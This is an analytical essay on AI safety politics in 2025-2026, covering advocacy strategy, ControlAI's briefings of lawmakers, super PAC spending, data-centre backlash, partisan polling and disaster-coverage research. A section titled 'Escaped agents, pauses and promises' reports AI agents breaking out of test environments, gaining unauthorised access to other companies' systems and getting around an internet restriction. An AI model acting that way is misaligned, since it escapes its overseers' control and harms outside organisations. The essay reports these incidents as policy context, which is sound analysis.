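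*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in 2026 by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes the opposite case. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. The risk of extinction alone was not drawing large crowds. A march against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and PauseAI's largest protest, in London a month earlier, drew about 300. Around the same time, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. McCoy regards jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of the same problem that worries safety researchers, which is that a few companies can do what they like.

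Leicht and McCoy could both be right, since a coalition may be the only way to be heard and may still leave extinction out of its final bill. Much depends on whether one measure can serve everyone in the coalition. Letting inspectors stop an unsafe model could protect children from a harmful chatbot and also reduce the risk of losing control, whereas limiting data centres' water use would do neither. Leicht conceded to Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution.

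Leicht also feared that paid organising would make real opposition look fake. Supporters of a movement had told him that votes count no matter who organises the voters. He replied that a politician cares little about 5,000 activists for their own sake, but treats them as a sign of what many other people think. If she learns that donors recruited the activists, she can no longer rely on that sign, and she may start to discount people who would have complained anyway.

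Leicht's last objection was that protesters could hurt the experts' reputation. Few people knew much about AI safety, so they might judge the whole field by a protester's worst moment. He thought the field had already suffered from its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who had been one of its donors. The climate studies suggest that moderate groups can gain from a radical flank if people can tell the two apart, but that is harder when the same donors fund both.

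Leicht accepted some public campaigning but preferred narrow groups that could credibly speak for one set of people. His example was Encode, a youth organisation that had worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Similar groups could represent artists or workers. This is a sensible compromise, but his own objection about money still applies. If safety donors funded a dozen such groups, an opponent who found out could call all of them fronts.

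### Leaving it to officials

Others in the field went further and argued in 2025 that AI risk should remain mainly a matter for officials and experts. They said that a small audience is less likely to split along party lines and easier to speak to honestly than a crowd. Persuading officials may also be quicker, they argued, which matters if dangerous AI is only a few years away. They cited biological weapons and asteroid impacts as risks that governments had handled well without popular demand.

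These examples are weaker than they look. A search for asteroids costs little, and no industry loses money from it. Even so, publicity played a part. In July 1994 television audiences around the world watched a comet strike Jupiter, and that month a US House committee asked NASA to plan a search for large asteroids. Biological weapons are a worse example. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and governments agreed on a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. More public attention might not have prevented that, but the case is poor evidence that quiet diplomacy solved the problem.

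The inside strategy had achieved results on AI too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, credits people inside companies with securing computing power for safety research, and advocates in government with getting testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act. It also calls the successes in government fragile. Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order, and the EU was preparing to weaken its act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later. Hardly any voters probably noticed, as Culpepper would expect.

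### Do lawmakers need persuading, or only telling?

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign aimed at lawmakers, thinks the field has misjudged what keeps politicians from acting. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he divided the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. He found persuasion the easiest step, because people do not want to die. Most lawmakers he dealt with had never heard the argument.

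Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported a campaign that named the risk of extinction and called for binding regulation. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, called "lack of awareness" the bottleneck. *The bottleneck is political will not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the risk.

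A reader of Alfour's essay counted the signatories and found that only 35 sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The reader then looked up five of the 35 and found that one had given a speech about the danger, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about matters such as deepfakes. Another reader pointed out that a politician gives up almost nothing by signing a statement. But a lawmaker who has merely heard the argument may not fight for a costly law that stops companies from making money.

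ControlAI's results refute the advice that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction. They do not yet show that politicians who listen will legislate, and Alfour accepts that helping lawmakers act is still a bottleneck. ControlAI doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. It holds private briefings and also reaches the public through advertisements and videos, but Miotti limits its message to superintelligence because he does not want to help build a coalition against technology in general. He shares Leicht's fear that other causes will take over the movement, but draws a different conclusion from it.

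### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Warnings about extinction may work less well on the public than on lawmakers. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

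They explain the result by saying that people avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives, but their test does not examine these explanations. It also forces people to rank messages, so the message in last place might still move many people who saw it alone. With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can lower a whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, which scored about average without its worst message.

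People do not always act on the messages they prefer. In focus groups, people worried a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of a political remedy. Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction did badly in both tests, but the results for jobs differed.

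Neither test shows what people would accept as a solution. Someone who signs a petition because she fears for her job might be satisfied by a retraining grant, which would do nothing to keep AI under control. Appealing to people's other worries also raises a question of honesty. One critic accused ControlAI of campaigning against deepfakes mainly to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, and the group has since concentrated on superintelligence. A campaigner who privately worries about extinction invites the same suspicion when she talks about children, unless she also cares about children and says openly that she worries about extinction.

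### A 99 to 1 vote and a frightening book

Leicht's best evidence that unorganised opinion can win was the defeat of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Republicans had added the ban to Trump's budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leicht credited popular opposition, which reached Republican senators through Bannon and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. PauseAI had also campaigned against the ban, but Leicht thought its role was too small compared with Bannon's for anyone to call the opposition manufactured.

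Fewer senators felt pressure than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Many Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected because they did not want to lose their powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. Public opinion probably made it easier for Republicans to defy their leaders, but resistance from state governments explains the vote at least as well.

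The vote let California pass SB 53 that September without a federal ban blocking it, and New York passed a similar law, but the vote did not make any AI system safer by itself. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Whether federal law should override state laws was still a key dispute between the campaign groups in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

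Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* two weeks after Leicht's essay. Leicht saw the title as a sign of how crude a popular movement's message would be. The book sold well and reached at least one powerful person, Sanders, who met both men in Berkeley in February 2026 and proposed his ban seven months later. As with *Superintelligence*, the easiest effect to trace came through one well-placed person rather than the mass of readers.

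Sanders had other reasons for his bill by then, including the summer's incidents and the coming elections. One of Alfour's readers also found the book's record discouraging, because many important people seemed to have read it, and more should have changed if they were as easy to persuade as Alfour thinks.

### Violence and the experts' reputation

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that he had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and that officers found a manifesto in his bag listing the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all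 forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, but they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

Earlier, in late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Transformer reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence at the time.

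Safety organisations fear guilt by association. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its head of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips spread of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI development down.

It is harder to tell whether the April attack damaged the experts. By September, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publicly supporting a ban on superintelligence. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also mentions ten House members from both parties who asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, so politicians had not stopped listening. But in the meantime, the incidents with escaped agents had given them a new reason to listen, which could have hidden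 some damage.

Transformer's reporter suggested that organised politics might prevent violence by giving angry people something else to do, and noted that decades of climate campaigning had not led to the attacks on oil executives that people might have feared. But the suspect had already found an organised group and, if the allegations are true, attacked anyway. No one can tell from one case whether warnings about extinction make such attacks more likely. On social media, people who seemed to care little about extinction cheered the attack because they disliked billionaires, which suggests that anger at AI executives does not depend on the safety movement.

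### What the campaign money bought

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
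| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Democratic primary in Manhattan | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

85% of the candidates backed by the industry's network were elected, compared with 59% for the other side. This is weak evidence of the network's influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had said almost nothing about AI.

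The Manhattan primary in June was a more direct contest, and Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost it. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, described him as buried by the technology industry's money, yet Public First reportedly spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Attacks may work better than praise, or Manhattan's Democrats may have chosen on other grounds. The result does show that heavy spending by AI safety advocates cannot guarantee a win.

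Defeating Bores had drawbacks for the industry. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores. The defeat also mobilised supporters of AI safety. This fits Schattschneider's account, since the public victory brought in people who had not been part of the fight.

The industry's spending did not reliably win it allies either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI regulation. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost.

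Opponents used the safety side's spending against it, as Leicht had predicted. Andreessen called efforts to publicise AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". This attack seems to have done little to make politicians doubt that voters disliked AI, probably because so much of the opposition came from residents with no connection to safety donors. That supports Leicht's view that spontaneous opposition has the most influence, but counts against his prediction that the movement's money would discredit everyone else's complaints.

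Some of the safety money also looks more like an effort to work through legislators than a popular movement. In North Carolina, Public First spent over $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a Democratic commission on AI, against a challenger from the left. It also helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. A House committee will now be able to consult colleagues who have negotiated such laws, whether or not voters chose them for that reason.

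### Data centres take over

Leicht's fear of a takeover came true in an unexpected way. The people who protested against data centres organised themselves, mostly over electricity, water, noise and land, instead of joining an AI safety movement and changing its purpose. They became the largest public force in AI politics, and advice to safety groups not to build a movement could not have prevented that.

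In 2025 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, wanted the state to be the centre of AI development. In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Public pressure is by far the best explanation for his reversal, since his own earlier position and Trump's support for data centres both gave him reason to keep approving them. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that some permits still went out until campaigners noticed and the state shut down its automatic system. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium on construction.

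It is less clear that this explains his defeat. Voters ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres, and Democrats did well across the country. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping to shape key races in the election, which gave Democrats control of Congress. That is plausible for close races, but a party that was winning anyway would also have won where it campaigned against data centres.

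The new restrictions would reduce the risk of losing control of AI only indirectly, because a moratorium on data centres does not require anyone to test a model or keep it from escaping. Fewer data centres could mean less computing power and slower progress, which would give researchers more time. But companies could build in another state or country instead. Talking Points Memo reported that, after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that built abroad, so he evidently thought they might.

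Election night brought some support for McCoy's hope that everyday complaints would bring extinction onto the agenda. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own products might wipe out humanity. Presenting the risk as an issue of wealth and power may help it reach people who would ignore a safety researcher, but it also makes the subject sound like one party's attack on the rich.

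### Escaped agents, pauses and promises

The clearest example of change without a campaign came in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta admitted a similar break-in. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and outside security tests for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around an internet restriction, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

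Visible failures explain these pauses best, because the companies acted on specific faults within weeks of finding them. Fear of voters, lawsuits and Congress may have made them act faster. Two major laboratories paused because software had broken into another company, while none had paused because of the open letter of 2023. The pauses also dealt directly with control of AI, which most of the year's political measures did not. But they were temporary, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Sanders's office said no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to stop if AI became unsafe. That was too harsh, though nobody outside the companies could force them to stay paused.

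The Sanders and Casar bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would let courts imprison people for up to 20 years or dissolve a company for violations. Sanders's office cited the escapes as its justification. But several possible presidential candidates were publishing AI plans that month, and Sanders had met with Yudkowsky and Soares five months before the first escape was disclosed, so the escapes were not the only cause. The bill addressed the risk more directly than any other measure of the year, though it had little chance in a Republican Congress.

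The employees who endorsed it had the most to lose. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Insiders like him base their views mostly on their own work rather than on street protest. Public attention still makes their statements useful, because a senator can quote them to voters who have already heard of the problem.

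Trump had taken a milder approach. In June he signed an order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. The order preceded the July break-ins, so they could not have prompted it. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors but had no legal force. By then the escapes had alarmed people, several company leaders were asking for more oversight, and the elections were five weeks away. Because these causes coincided, the timing does not show how much each contributed. Auditors could reduce the risk if they can see everything and publish their findings, but the accord gives no one the power to make a company act on them.

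State laws depended more on a few determined legislators. Wiener and Bores wrote theirs with help from experts, and most of their voters could not have described either law. Public support made the laws easier to defend. California's SB 53 and New York's law deal with catastrophic risks, mainly through published safety plans. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, targeted discrimination in decisions such as hiring. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, which suggests that a published plan can do little on its own.

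The midterms may do more to increase scrutiny of technology companies than to produce new laws. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas, and a Democratic majority can issue those without Republican help. A new law needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman emphasized the 60 votes after the election, and he had a point, because an industry that only wants to prevent a law can succeed even if many of the candidates it supports lose.

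## Has attention made AI a party issue? Polls from 2021 to 2026

After the 2026 midterms, the politics of AI looked a little like the politics of climate change. A Republican president was promoting data centres, and many Democrats had just won office by campaigning against them. Whether voters have divided in the same way is less clear. The best record comes from Pew, which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the percentage of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, who were more concerned than excited.

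| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. A Republican lead of 13 points became a Democratic lead of 7. The figures for all adults changed little because these two shifts offset each other.

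The parties swapped places between 2023 and 2026, but the gap between them was larger in 2023, so this is not polarisation in the strict sense of a widening gap. The gap has widened only since 2025, when it was close to zero, and one more survey could show whether it is still growing.

The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, while the share who were equally excited and concerned rose from 31% to 40%. Among Democrats, the equally divided share fell from 40% to 34%.

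Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Guber's climate polls showed a similar pattern, where opinion changed most among the people most likely to know their party's position.

Some people will have changed parties instead of changing their views on AI, but that cannot explain much of the swing. Party switching alone could have lowered Republican concern from 59% to 49% only if the party had grown by about a fifth and none of the newcomers were more concerned than excited (59 out of 120 is 49%). *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a separate survey series. The share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the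 public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The national figure again hardly moved.

### More agreement on the goal than on the pace

Democrats and Republicans can feel differently about AI and still agree on policy. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, according to Boston 25 News. They differed more on speed. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans also gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more to the environment.

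Earlier polls had found the parties closer on the speed of AI development. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, while Trump was arguing against a slowdown. But the two organisations use different samples and wordings, and even one pollster's figures can vary considerably. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later, the share of independents who said "too fast" had dropped from 69% to 59%, although the Republican share had changed little.

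Regulation divides the parties more than control does, but most people in both parties want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. Independents were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans, perhaps because some Republicans were reluctant to criticise a government run by their own party.

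Republicans are more worried than Democrats about some AI topics. After the midterms, Sacred Heart University polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey about misleading political content made with AI. More than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). Three north-eastern states don't represent the whole country, but the result illustrates that "concern about AI" covers many different worries, and the parties don't divide the same way on all of them.

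### Half the country agrees with neither party

For years, people who care about climate change have tended to trust Democrats more. Neither party has that advantage on AI. In July 2026, 23% of Americans agreed more with Republicans on AI policy, 22% agreed more with Democrats, and 51% agreed with neither. On the environment and climate, 30% agreed more with Republicans, 44% agreed more with Democrats, and 24% agreed with neither, according to Pew Research Center's *Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows as public is divided* (2026).

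Polls that seem to show one party ahead on AI disagree about which one. Fox News (2026) reported in April that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% preferred Republicans. Nearly everyone picked a party in that poll, whereas half of Pew's respondents said "neither". On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. The lead changed sides within a week, which suggests that many voters are guessing.

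Other polls that let people decline to choose a party got results like Pew's. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% of voters said both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, only about half of even committed supporters said their own party would handle AI better.

This leaves room for a campaign that wants support from both parties, though perhaps not for long. Some of the 51% have probably looked at both parties' positions and disliked them. Others may not know what the positions are and could divide by party once they find out. Americans had heard about global warming for nearly ten years before their opinions split by party.

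### How much AI counted in the 2026 vote

A party can also make an issue its own by caring about it more than the other party does. In an October 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 54% of voters who backed Democrats for Congress called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans, a gap of 20 points. The gap on environment and climate policy was 51 points, the second largest among the sixteen issues in the poll. Among all voters, AI ranked eleventh, one point behind gun policy.

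Even a 20-point gap overstates how much the parties differ on AI in particular, because Democratic voters rated nearly every issue as more important than Republican voters did that autumn. Averaged over all sixteen issues, 59% of Democratic voters gave the top rating, compared with 46% of Republican voters. The averages still differ by 10 points without investigations into Trump, an issue hardly any Republicans cared about. So between half and two-thirds of the AI gap may reflect Democrats' general eagerness to vote against the party in power. The same correction would remove only a quarter or less of the climate gap.

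Ratings of an issue's importance do not measure disagreement either, since supporters of both parties can call guns very important while wanting opposite laws. Data centres were the part of the AI debate that voters knew best, and in both parties most voters who had a preference disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. Among Democratic voters, it was 75% and 5%. The party difference was mostly between opposition and indifference, as 42% of Republicans did not mind either way, compared with 20% of Democrats.

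Exit polls show the same pattern. Most self-described Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas also opposed one in each state for which the network published results. Democrats may have gained votes from the issue, but not by persuading only their own supporters.

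### Why the parties changed places

Concern changed at different times in the two parties, which helps in judging explanations. Between 2023 and 2024 it fell by 4 points among Republicans and did not change among Democrats. Between 2024 and 2025 it fell by 5 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. In the last year it rose by another 5 among Democrats and fell by only 1 among Republicans. Any explanation has to account for both the Republican fall and the Democratic rise.

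More public attention does not by itself make AI a party issue. The largest rise in concern about AI in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and warnings about extinction put AI on front pages. Concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap barely moved. When the parties did separate later, Americans' self-reported knowledge of AI was fairly stable. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 47% said in April 2025 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 45% said so in March 2026.

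Republicans and Democrats had also heard about AI at similar rates. In a questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 73% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said they had heard a lot or some about it. Attention could still help divide the parties, because two people can watch the same amount of news and draw opposite conclusions if they trust different politicians, as Guber found with climate change. In that case, voters learn their party's position by paying attention, but politicians decide what that position is.

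The change of president fits the timing best, since 10 points of the 20-point swing came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when Trump replaced Biden. Trump's support for faster development could have both reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats, and none of the other explanations accounts for both reactions. This explanation also fits an undated poll in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, in which Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

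People may be reacting more to who is president than to what he says about AI. Opinions on the economy changed in a similar way. Before the 2022 midterms, under Biden, 92% of Republican voters and 65% of Democratic voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote. In 2026, under Trump, the figures were 82% and 88%. The gap between the parties shifted by 33 points, more than it did on AI, and the parties' views of technology are unlikely to explain that. If concern about AI follows the same pattern, the shift on AI could reverse under the next Democratic president.

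But the series covers only one change of president, and other things changed at the same time. Many conservatives had seen the technology companies as hostile to them, especially in how they moderated social media. By 2025 several of the companies' leaders were publicly courting Trump, which could have improved conservatives' view of the industry and worsened liberals' view. His presidency also can't explain the 4-point fall among Republicans before the 2024 election, though a change that small might be chance.

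Data centres are a poor explanation for most of the swing. Opposition to them grew through 2026, according to survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo, but 14 points of the 20-point swing had already happened by Pew's 2025 survey. Local opposition among Republicans should also have made them more worried about AI, not less. Data centres more plausibly explain the last 5-point rise among Democrats. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the previous year, and the environment matters more to Democrats. But dislike of AI may also lead people to oppose data centres. In the exit polls, people who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, and some of them may have disliked AI before anyone proposed one nearby.

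Fear for jobs has followed the same pattern as general concern. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, the figures were 68% and 75%. If people were responding only to seeing AI replace workers, both figures should have risen. Democrats may be more exposed, since graduates in office jobs lean towards the party, but that seems too little to explain a 17-point rise among Democrats and none among Republicans. More probably, something changed how Democrats felt about AI, or about the country's future under Trump, and this changed their answers about jobs.

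### Missing experiments and a wider comparison

An experiment could separate the effect of party cues from these other causes. Researchers would describe the same AI safety rule to everyone and randomly assign people to hear that Republicans proposed it, that Democrats did, or nothing about who proposed it. If support hardly differed between the groups, people would probably have their own views about the rule. Merkley and Stecula used party cues this way for climate science, but published experiments like this on AI policy are hard to find. For now, the evidence that party cues moved opinion on AI comes from timing and comparisons between groups.

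The largest recent experiment on AI policy did not include political parties. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. People's position between left and right did not affect their choices or predict how strongly they agreed that AI needs regulation, whereas how risky they thought AI was affected their choices and predicted their agreement.

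This suggests that nothing about AI makes the left fear it and the right welcome it. But the result pools respondents from seven countries, and only 14% were American, so a division in the United States might not show up in the average. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China and Germany, and people can agree that a technology "requires regulation" without giving anything up. Americans disagree more when pollsters ask about an actual government's record, as Annenberg did.

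A European survey did find a small difference between left and right. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 95.4% of people on the left and 87.2% on the right supported regulating AI. Only about a fifth of all respondents had heard of the European Union's AI rules, so most had reached their view without following the politics of the law.

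## What evidence would settle the question

Polls on AI show when the parties switched positions but not why, and the histories of ozone, AIDS and climate change leave similar gaps. The question is also hard to settle because "attention helps" and "attention hurts" are too vague to disprove. Someone who thinks attention helps can cite research funding if no law passes, or a new law if funding falls. The dispute would be easier to settle if each side defended numerical claims.

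| Claim | Measure | What could make the number misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attention raises research money and staff | Yearly spending on the risk, and how many people work on it full time | Old projects with new labels, or money taken from a neighbouring field |
| Attention raises the chance of a law | Share of bills that legislators consider, and share of those that pass | Laws that provide no money or require nothing |
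| Attention widens the party gap | Difference between the parties' supporters on the same survey question every year | People who change party without changing their opinion |
| Attention worsens the match between measures and risk | How closely spending follows experts' estimates of harm | Risks that look small because existing spending keeps them small |
| Attention shortens a law's life | Years until a legislature repeals or weakens it | Laws that survive on paper without a budget |

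Each claim is false if the number would have been the same or moved the other way without the attention. All five claims could be true at once.

Whether the measures taken match the risk is probably the hardest of these to test, but research on American disasters shows that it is possible. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared government spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. It estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, as quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2021). The voting result only partly supports the critics of publicity, since voters may ignore preparedness because they never hear about it. But it is worrying for any catastrophe that would leave no survivors to receive relief.

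### When other news gets in the way

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. The same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered a similar storm in India on their evening broadcasts. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released US aid.

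Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, used such accidents of timing to measure the effect of coverage on American relief for 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Disasters that the networks covered were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. But worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, and the difference fell to between 13 and 16 points when the researchers controlled for the number of people killed or otherwise affected. Unobserved differences in severity may explain part of the remaining gap.

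"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, because both affect coverage but have nothing to do with how bad a disaster is. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by about 4 percentage points, and the chance of relief fell by about 3. This ratio implies that coverage decided whether relief was given in roughly three-quarters of the disasters that were on the edge of being news. The full calculation found that coverage raised the chance of relief for these disasters by about 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at another time.

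The 70-point effect applies only to borderline disasters. The United States would have sent help after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake regardless of news coverage, and many small disasters would have received no help even with coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg thought the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

Their method assumes that the Olympics and other big stories affect relief only through news coverage, not by distracting officials. To check this for the Olympics, they left out the politically charged summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and disasters during the remaining Games were still less likely to receive relief. To check it for other big stories, they dropped the third of each year's disasters that coincided with the most competing news, and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed. But when they used the Olympics alone, they estimated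 that coverage raised the chance of relief by 110 percentage points, which is impossible. Chance error can easily produce such a figure, but the result is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect. The researchers also could not tell whether officials were responding to voters or to what they themselves saw on television.

The study also offers unusually good evidence that attention can make the response to a risk less proportionate to the harm. To have the same chance of coverage, a food shortage had to kill about 39,000 times as many people as a volcano. Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that victims of volcanoes and earthquakes gained at the expense of victims of famines and epidemics. But they did not show that total aid was fixed, so coverage may have added help for some people without taking it from others.

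For climate change, researchers could test whether legislators introduce more climate bills after floods in quiet news weeks than after floods in busy ones. Fetzer and Garg (2025) have assembled 135 million articles from 466 news sources, so measuring the coverage is practical. But they found that floods, droughts and extreme temperatures receive less coverage than earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and a story about a flood may never mention the climate. A larger obstacle is that a climate law takes years, over which busy and quiet weeks average out, whereas an ambassador could release up to $25,000 of aid within days.

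There are too few AI incidents to study in this way. Only 448 of the 5,212 disasters, about 9%, overlapped with an Olympics in the researchers' measure. At that rate, one or two of 20 AI incidents would. A company can also choose when to disclose that its model broke into another firm's computers, and may prefer a day when the news is full, whereas nobody chooses when an earthquake happens. A law that fixed the date of disclosure would at least remove that choice.

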